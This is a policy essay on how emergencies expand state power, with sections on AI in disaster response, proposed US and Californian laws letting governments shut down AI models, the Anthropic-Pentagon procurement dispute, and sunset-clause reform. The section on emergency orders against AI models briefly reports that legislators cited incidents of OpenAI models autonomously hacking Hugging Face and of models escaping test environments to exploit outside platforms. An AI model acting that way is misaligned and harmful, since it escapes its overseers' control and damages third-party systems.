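AI adds another kind of power that can outlast an emergency, because a model can keep patterns it learned from data that the government has since deleted. A law that requires officials to erase emergency records may therefore still leave them with models trained on those records. An emergency law could require the government to delete those models too. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar duty in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete the pictures of users who had closed their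 accounts and the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

Government contracts can also strengthen suppliers. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies produced 48.6% more software products within two years of their first police contract after local unrest, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. This matches Higgs's account of why emergency programmes last, since each new contract gives a business a reason to defend the programme.

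However, a system adopted in a crisis lasts only if the government keeps paying for it afterwards, because models become outdated, cameras break and licences cost money. Where surveillance does persist, an emergency may not have caused it. New Orleans and France had ordinary policing reasons for most of their cameras.

### AI tools already used in disasters

Governments already use AI in ecological emergencies, mostly to find fires, people and damaged buildings. The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,000 cameras. Since 2023, software has scanned the footage for smoke and alerted the state fire service, whose staff check each alert. In its first two months, the software reportedly spotted 77 fires before anyone called 911.

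The US Defense Department sponsored xView2, software that maps damage by comparing satellite images from before and after a disaster. It outlines each building and grades the damage. Rescue teams used it after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Fire services also fly drones to look for survivors and hot spots, often with software that helps detect them.

There seems to be no well-documented case of police using smoke-detection or damage-mapping software against protesters or political opponents. One reason is that a mountaintop smoke-detection camera is poorly placed to identify people in a street, and a satellite image shows roofs rather than faces. Police could also have kept some cases secret, as police in New Orleans did with their use of facial recognition for years. But without evidence of such reuse, these tools do not support the worry that ecological emergencies could become a pretext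 for concentrating state power.

Drones are a more realistic concern because the same aircraft can film a flood or a crowd. In spring 2020, Paris police used drones to enforce the pandemic lockdown until the Conseil d'État ordered them to stop. That December, the court also ordered them to stop using drones to watch demonstrations. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection has flown Predator drones over flooded areas, and in May 2020 it flew one over protests in Minneapolis.

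Both examples show that a government can use the same equipment for rescue and surveillance, so the rules governing each flight matter more than the original reason for buying it. Neither example shows a disaster tool becoming a police tool, because the Paris police already had drones and the American agency had bought its own to watch the border.

Distributing relief may be a more important use of AI than monitoring cameras. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the charity GiveDirectly used Google software that combined damage maps with data on poverty to find badly hit areas in Florida. It then offered residents $700 each through a phone app. Such software can get money to people quickly, but a government could use it to withhold help from opponents. In Rahman and colleagues' account of storms, citizens accept repression in exchange for relief. A ruler who could target relief household by household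 would have much more bargaining power in that exchange.

Officials can discriminate without AI. After Hurricane Milton in 2024, a supervisor at the US disaster agency told relief workers to avoid homes with signs supporting Trump. Workers reported the instruction, and the agency fired her. A hidden rule in relief software might affect far more homes without any worker noticing.

### Emergency orders against AI models

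AI may also become a reason for new emergency powers. In 2026, American politicians proposed several ways for a government to shut down or block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who could act | Main power | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Department of Homeland Security | Order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Draft Senate bill | Federal government | Block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
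| Californian recommendations | State government | Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and cap AI that designs its own successors | Published in November 2026 |
| Californian ballot measure | A new commission | Issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm | Proposed |

A House bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government could order a shutdown. A Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it could move power from the states to Washington as well as from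 companies to the government. In California, a ballot measure would let a commission delay some increases in a model's capabilities, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

The case for these powers rests on recent events. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited an incident in which OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A model that spreads through computer networks could do great harm before a legislature met, so it fits Goitein's definition of an emergency far better than a drought does.

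Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency happens. The warning is reasonable, but passing a law in advance is different from declaring an emergency in advance. A legislature that waits for a disaster will write the law in haste or leave the executive to improvise.

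A law that defines the danger as loosely as the one behind the coal plant orders could let officials shut down a model because it embarrassed them, or threaten to shut it down until its developer cooperated. In a flood or blackout, millions of people might be using that model to find out what was happening. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk.

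The Californian proposal also shows how an older plan can return in a crisis, as Higgs would expect. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024 and revived the idea in September 2026 after alarm over rogue AI incidents. But the incidents also provided new information about the danger, so the proposal's age does not make it a pretext.

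At the start of December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week to let agencies begin administrative work on AI safety laws that the legislature had not yet passed. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, also wants "real shutdown authority" in law. The order would only let agencies prepare to use such a power, which the legislature could still refuse to grant.

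### When a supplier refuses

A government that buys AI from a company depends on that company, which could refuse to help with surveillance just as a soldier could refuse an order. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested how much protection such a refusal offers.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A company with that label can lose government business.

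The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

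The government's argument has some force. An army cannot safely rely on a system that its supplier might change or restrict during an operation, and voters did not elect the company to set military policy. But Anthropic asked for its limits openly, so the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without designating the company a risk. Punishing a supplier for requesting limits also discourages other suppliers from requesting them.

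California has given suppliers some protection. The Governor of California (2026) ordered the state's information security chief to review new federal designations. If the chief finds one improper, state agencies will receive guidance that makes it easy to keep buying from the designated company. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) notes that many observers interpreted the order as a response to the Anthropic dispute. A large state can reduce a company's financial losses, but it cannot make the Pentagon accept the company's terms.

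A supplier's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard. It can delay a surveillance programme and draw public attention to it, as the Anthropic dispute did. But the government needs only one willing competitor, and it can also use an open model, which anyone can download and run. Rozenshtein points out that, for this reason, Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using its Llama model.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company can build hidden loyalties into them. This is sensible protection against such a company, but it also makes it easier for a rogue government to replace a supplier that objects. Congress could reduce the need to rely on suppliers' objections by passing legal limits on domestic surveillance, which would apply whichever model the government used.

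## What the cases share and which safeguards held

Legal limits on surveillance and other government powers work only if someone is willing and able to enforce them. South Korea's parliament ended martial law within hours, and Norway's data regulator stopped a tracking app within two months, but Hungary's parliament and courts left the government's emergency powers in place for years. Asking the same six questions about ten emergencies helps explain why the outcomes differed.

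| Case | Trigger and danger | Power gained, and at whose expense | Main tools | Duration | What ended it | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic, 1930 | Hurricane; real | Martial law and spending powers, from Congress and opponents | Troops, jail, relief | About 4 years | Apparently Trujillo himself | His dictatorship |
| US, after Katrina | Hurricane; real | Wider grounds for using troops at home, from governors | National Guard and army; no president used the power | 15 months | Repeal by Congress | A military plan; a ban on gun seizures |
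| France, 2015 | Terrorist attacks; real | House arrest and searches without a judge, from courts and citizens | Police orders | Almost 2 years | Expiry, after a replacement law | Narrower versions of four powers |
| Israel, COVID-19 | Pandemic; real | Tracking without consent, from citizens | Counter-terrorism phone database | About 16 months, with interruptions | Expiry, after a court had narrowed it | The older database |
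| Singapore, COVID-19 | Pandemic; real | Contact data that police could also obtain, from citizens | App and tokens | Almost 3 years | The government | Data from one murder case |
| China, COVID-19 | Pandemic; real | Control over movement, from citizens | Health codes | Almost 3 years | The government | Some codes with new uses |
| Norway, COVID-19 | Pandemic; real | Location and contact data, from volunteers | App | 2 months | Data regulator | A less intrusive app |
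| Hungary, 2020 | Pandemic, then war; real but stretched | Decrees that override laws, from parliament and towns | Over 1,000 decrees | 6 years, with one break | Expiry, after an election | Mostly economic rules |
| US energy emergency, 2025 | Rising electricity demand; real but stretched | Orders to power plants and faster reviews, from Congress and states | Agency orders | Since January 2025 | Still in force | Not yet known |
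| South Korea, 2024 | "Anti-state" forces; invented | Ban on politics and control of the media, from parliament | Troops and police | 6 hours | Vote in parliament | Stricter martial law rules |

These ten cases are not a random sample. They attracted attention because a government went unusually far or because somebody stopped it, and they are few compared with the 853 declarations of emergency in Bjørnskov and Voigt's data. They can therefore show how a safeguard works or fails, but not how often. Only two of them began with a natural disaster.

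Nine of the ten cases involved a real danger, so a rule requiring only that a danger exist would have ruled out only President Yoon's case. The abuses mostly happened when governments used their powers against people who had nothing to do with the danger, such as climate activists in Paris and bank depositors in Zhengzhou. A better rule would require each measure to be connected to the danger, a requirement that France's highest administrative court declined to impose in 2015.

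Most of the governments also relied on powers they already had. France used a 1955 law, Israel used a database almost two decades old, and Singapore's police used their ordinary power to demand evidence. The main exception among the legal powers was the disaster provision passed after Katrina, which Congress repealed before any president used it. Higgs expects officials to bring old plans to a new crisis, and officials in these cases also used old laws. It is therefore best to limit emergency powers before an emergency begins.

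How long the danger lasted explains little about how long the powers did. The same pandemic led to two months of central tracking in Norway and almost two years of rule by decree in Hungary. No court ended any of the ten emergency powers outright. Three expired, but each only after something else had changed: France had passed a replacement law, Israel's Supreme Court had restricted the tracking, and Orbán had lost an election.

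### When the emergency ends but the power stays

Formally ending an emergency and removing its powers are separate steps, and either can happen without the other. France ended its state of emergency in 2017 but kept control orders and police searches of homes. President Trump did the reverse in 2026. After losing in the Supreme Court, he ended his tariffs but kept the emergency he had declared to impose them.

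Removing a power that outlasts an emergency usually takes a second decision. Singapore ended most check-ins in 2022 but did not finish deleting its records until 2024. Hungary's new parliament had to choose which decrees to turn into law before they lapsed. Nobody made such a decision about Israel's phone database, because the government had not created it for the pandemic. The end of Hungary's state of danger did not force a review of its facial recognition law either, because that law was ordinary legislation.

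### Where each safeguard held and failed

The safeguards that held usually relied on someone who did not answer to the executive, had a reason to resist and could act in time. Where one of these conditions was missing, the safeguard often had no effect in practice.

Legislatures checked emergency powers best when a simple majority could end the emergency and the government did not control that majority. South Korea met both conditions. In Hungary, parliament could refuse each extension, but the governing party had enough votes to approve them. In the United States, the House voted 248 to 181 and the Senate 53 to 36 to end Trump's border wall emergency, according to the Cato Institute. Those votes were 38 and 7 short of the two-thirds needed to override his veto.

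Party loyalty also weakens routine supervision. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency. The Heritage Foundation reports that Congress ignored this duty until the border wall dispute. The foundation expects Congress to supervise a president mainly when the other party controls Congress.

A sunset clause depends on the same majority. France repeatedly postponed the end of its camera trial, and Hungary's parliament approved every extension the government requested. Apart from its temporary pandemic rules, Israel has been under a general state of emergency since 1948. *Permanent Emergency*, a study of how constitutions regulate emergencies, describes how the Knesset's renewals became routine, although the law allows it to decide afresh every year. Very short limits worked better. Israel's emergency regulations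 on the Omicron variant lasted five days, and the government let them lapse because it expected to lose a vote on a new law.

Courts were better at deciding whether a measure fitted a particular law than whether there was an emergency. American judges struck down tariffs and a coal plant order because they did not fit the laws invoked. But courts often acted late, and France's judges deferred most to the government soon after the attacks. Abiri and Guidi argue in *The Pandemic Constitution* that judges responded to COVID-19 restrictions "incoherently and ineffectively" because they lacked recent precedents. Floods and wildfires recur, so judges could develop better rules for them over time. Those rules would not help if a leader ignored the court, as El Salvador's president did.

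State governors defeated the post-Katrina disaster power because they had allies in both parties in Congress. Hungarian towns had no such allies, and a decree ended their lawsuits. Local authorities can also commit the abuse themselves. City police confiscated the guns in New Orleans, and city officials changed the health codes in Zhengzhou.

Norway's data regulator acted before anyone had misused the data, but this is only one success, and the app was voluntary and doing little good. France's data protection authority has a weaker role in approving cameras, because a prefect only has to inform it of each permit.

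Refusal by soldiers and officials is the safeguard that AI threatens most directly. It worked in South Korea because the plan needed many people and was plainly illegal. It did much less in Hungary, where most officials were applying published rules, and in Zhengzhou, where a few people could change the health codes.

An election removed Orbán, but only after he had governed under emergency rule for six years and won another election during that time, in April 2022. Voters judge a government on its whole record, so they may re-elect one even if they dislike its emergency powers. A new leader may also want to keep some of the powers, as Macron did in 2017.

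### Section 215, a sunset clause that eventually worked

The PATRIOT Act of 2001 provides a much longer test of sunset clauses. Its Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court to order the handover of "any tangible thing" for investigations into terrorism or espionage. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains that the FBI could previously demand business records only from transport companies, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental firms. It also had to give specific reasons to believe that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent, a requirement that Section 215 removed.

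Congress set the power to expire at the end of 2005. By 2011 it had extended the deadline at least six times, for periods ranging from about five weeks to four years.

For most of this time, the public did not know about the most sweeping use of Section 215, the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The records included who called whom and when, but not what they said. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog, concluded in 2014 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015.

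The sunset clause then gave the programme's critics leverage, because Congress had to vote again to keep the power. Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015. A day later, Congress restored it until December 2019 through the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to get those linked to a particular phone number or similar identifier.

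The new programme was narrower but still large. According to the PCLOB, the NSA received more than 151 million records in 2016 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, and the 2018 records covered over 19 million phone numbers. The programme cost more than $100 million over about three years. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, reports that the programme contributed to 15 intelligence reports, of which only two gave the FBI unique information. One of those two led to a new investigation.

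The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 after repeated errors in the data. It also dismantled the collection equipment, according to the watchdog's chairman in *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*. This is a rare example of an agency giving up both a surveillance programme and the means to run it while the law still allowed it.

Congress extended Section 215 once more, to 15 March 2020. According to the digital rights group EFF, the House then passed a three-year extension, but the House and Senate never agreed on the same bill, and the power lapsed. A year later Congress had still not restored it.

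The Department of Justice (2020) told two senators that the FBI could still use the expired power in investigations that had begun before the deadline, and had done so a limited number of times. In newer cases it could use grand jury subpoenas, national security letters (which demand certain records without a judge's approval) or other court orders. It also kept the power to demand the four older kinds of business records. The department said these substitutes left "critical gaps", because some investigations of foreigners involve no suspected crime and so do not qualify for criminal tools.

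The law on business records had returned roughly to where it stood before the 2001 attacks, which fits Posner and Vermeule's view better than Higgs's. But this took more than 18 years and followed a leak, a critical watchdog report and a court ruling, and the programme at issue had produced almost nothing. A sunset clause forces legislators to decide whether to renew a power, but they can decide well only if they know how the government is using it.

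A power may also expire for reasons unrelated to its value. Section 702, a separate law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications through American companies, lapsed for the first time in June 2026. The lapse followed a failed House vote, according to *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires Because Donald Trump Tried To Tie It* (2026) blames Trump's attempt to link the renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass, and warns that the lapse may be temporary. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) reports disagreement about what would change in practice.

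### Making each renewal harder

The American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of sunset clause in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He was writing about terrorist attacks, but the method could apply to other emergencies. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, and each further extension would require a larger majority, up to 80%. The figures below assume that the percentages apply to all members.

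| Period | Share needed | US House of Representatives (435 members) | Hungarian parliament (199 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one or two weeks | No vote | – | – |
| Next two months | Simple majority | 218 | 100 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 120 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 140 |
| Each two months after that | 80% | 348 | 160 |

After about six and a half months, 88 members of the House could end an emergency by withholding their votes, without having to show that the danger had passed. The government could still ask for an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority but goes through normal debate.

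Trump's border wall emergency would probably have failed at the first vote, since a majority of the House opposed it. Orbán's two-thirds majority gave him at least 133 votes in parliament, enough for the 60% stage but seven short of the 70% stage, so he would have needed opposition votes after about four and a half months. But 133 votes were also enough to amend the constitution, so his party could have abolished the rule.

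Requiring a larger majority for each extension of an emergency does little to restrain a government while the country is frightened. A week after the Paris attacks of 2015, the lower house of the French parliament approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. A government could also reset the requirement by declaring a new emergency, as Hungary did when it replaced its pandemic emergency with one based on the war in Ukraine. Fires and droughts would offer that opportunity every summer unless the law counted repeated emergencies together.

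South Africa's constitution contains a milder version of the idea. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. A simple majority can approve the first extension, but every later one needs 60% of members.

### Letting emergencies expire without a vote

Most current American proposals keep the simple majority but reverse the default, so that an emergency would expire after a few days or weeks unless both houses of Congress approved it. The Supreme Court's ruling against the legislative veto would not prevent this, because Congress would pass an ordinary measure and send it to the president.

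The proposals differ mainly in how long the president can act alone. Reason's *Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden Pitch New Limitations on Presidential Emergency* describes the shortest limit, 72 hours. Another bill from 2019 allowed 60 days, according to the Cato Institute's *Emergency Exit Strategy*. The Brennan Center's latest plan allows 30 days. Somin (2026) quotes and largely supports that plan in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*.

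| Proposal | Time before Congress must approve | Later approval |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Wyden bill, 2019 | 72 hours | After 90 days |
| Braver and Somin, 2026 | 10 to 14 days | New legislation for any continuation |
| Cato Institute | About 20 days | Every year |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 days | Every year |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | 30 days | Every year |

The Heritage Foundation would add an absolute limit of two years, so that Congress could not renew an emergency forever. It takes the number from the constitutional rule that Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time, even during an invasion.

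The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin propose more than a deadline. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, argues that presidents too often try to turn emergency powers into blank checks. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), economic sanctions under IEEPA would expire after 30 or 60 days unless extended, depending on whether Congress was in session. Courts could examine whether the sanctions responded to a genuine threat, and the president could not use them against democratic allies. The plan would also tighten the rules on using troops at home, including the Insurrection Act.

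Braver and Somin's chapter for a forthcoming Cato handbook, abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), calls for new laws and for courts that do not defer to the president. The Heritage Foundation doubts that judges would enforce a legal definition of "emergency". Judges lack expertise in terrorism or disease, and a ruling against a false emergency could restrict a president facing a real one later. Recent American rulings suggest that judges have become more willing to examine individual measures, but they still avoid questioning the emergency declaration itself. A deadline is therefore the more dependable part of their plan, because it works without a judge.

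Sanctions are the largest gap in several bills. More than 90% of modern national emergencies have relied on IEEPA, according to the Cato Institute, but the ARTICLE ONE Act exempts such emergencies from its 30-day limit. The usual reason for exempting them is that Congress would otherwise face too many votes on uncontroversial sanctions. Cato endorses a proposal by Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center, under which Congress would renew all existing sanctions programmes in one yearly vote and members could propose removing individual ones.

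Reform has support in both parties. House and Senate committees approved versions of it by large margins in 2024, but Congress has not enacted it. Even with an expiry rule, a president whose party controls both houses could often win approval. Republicans controlled both when Trump declared the energy emergency in 2025, so the rule might not have stopped it.

### Do tight limits push leaders outside the law?

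A leader who faces a disaster and has no legal way to respond may break the law, and the public may approve. Alexander Hamilton made this argument in *The Federalist* in 1787. He warned against restrictions that a government could not observe, because each necessary violation would weaken respect for the constitution and make unnecessary violations easier. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* raises a similar concern that a narrow definition of an emergency could prevent a president from acting when many people think there is one.

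Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful declarations were more common where a second chamber had to approve them. This gives the objection some support, though stricter rules also give a government more requirements to violate.

Clear limits also help even when a leader ignores them. Yoon broke rules on cabinet approval and on parliament's right to meet, which gave soldiers a reason to hold back and the Constitutional Court grounds to remove him. Orbán's government had such broad legal powers that it could do much of what it wanted without giving officials an obvious reason to refuse.

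The objection is therefore stronger against narrow definitions than against early deadlines. A president with 20 or 30 days can evacuate a city, send troops and release money before Congress votes. A 72-hour limit is riskier, because a flood or an attack could keep legislators from meeting. The Miller Center suggests letting a declaration last until 60 days into the next session of Congress, which avoids that problem but could leave the president in sole control for many months.

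### Safeguards that would also reach AI systems

Time limits on emergency declarations would not switch off a camera network or delete a trained model, so a government that used AI in a disaster would need separate rules for the data and software. There seems to be no study comparing how well such rules work, so the evidence comes from individual cases, most of them involving older technology.

Deletion duties have the best record. Norway and Singapore both deleted pandemic data, though Singapore took much longer. In 2018, the NSA began deleting all the phone records it had received under the 2015 law because it could not separate the lawful ones from the rest. Separating lawful from unlawful data is harder still once a model has been trained on both, since engineers cannot easily remove what it learned from particular records. The duty therefore has to cover models too, as it did in the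 Everalbum case.

Limits on reusing data are useful if they override older powers, as Singapore's law on contact-tracing data eventually did. But legislatures can loosen legal limits, as Hungary's parliament did when it gradually widened the permitted facial recognition searches until they covered jaywalking. France's ban on facial recognition in its camera trial has so far survived every extension of the trial.

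Audit logs record who used a system, when and for what. They cannot prevent misuse, but they can help an outsider find it. Israel's State Comptroller found four incidents in which the Shin Bet broke its rules on pandemic data, and an audit in New Orleans showed that official facial recognition searches rarely helped. Both reviews depended on access to records. But a log of the New Orleans police department's own searches could miss those that Project NOLA, a private organisation, ran for its officers. A logging rule would also have to cover searches that outside suppliers run for the police.

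Close supervision also has limits when a system is complicated. The NSA's phone records programme operated under a detailed law and court orders, and the agency worked hard to fix its errors. The PCLOB found that they still recurred, partly because the NSA was using business records that phone companies created for other purposes. An AI system that combines data from phone companies, shops and car cameras would probably have more such errors, and officials might not notice them.

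Separate approval for each tool would prevent a general emergency law from authorising whatever technology the government considers useful. France comes closest to this, with a list of events that its camera software may detect and a permit for each use. But the prefects who grant the permits work for the central government. In Israel, the government almost automatically renewed its own permission to track phones. Norway's regulator, by contrast, was independent, and its objection to collecting location data led to an app that didn't collect any.

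This kind of approval suits ecological emergencies because many are predictable. Before the fire season, a legislature could authorise smoke detection and damage mapping, set deletion dates for the data, and require a separate vote for any tool that identifies people. Officials would then have the software they need, and rules for using it, on the first day of a fire.
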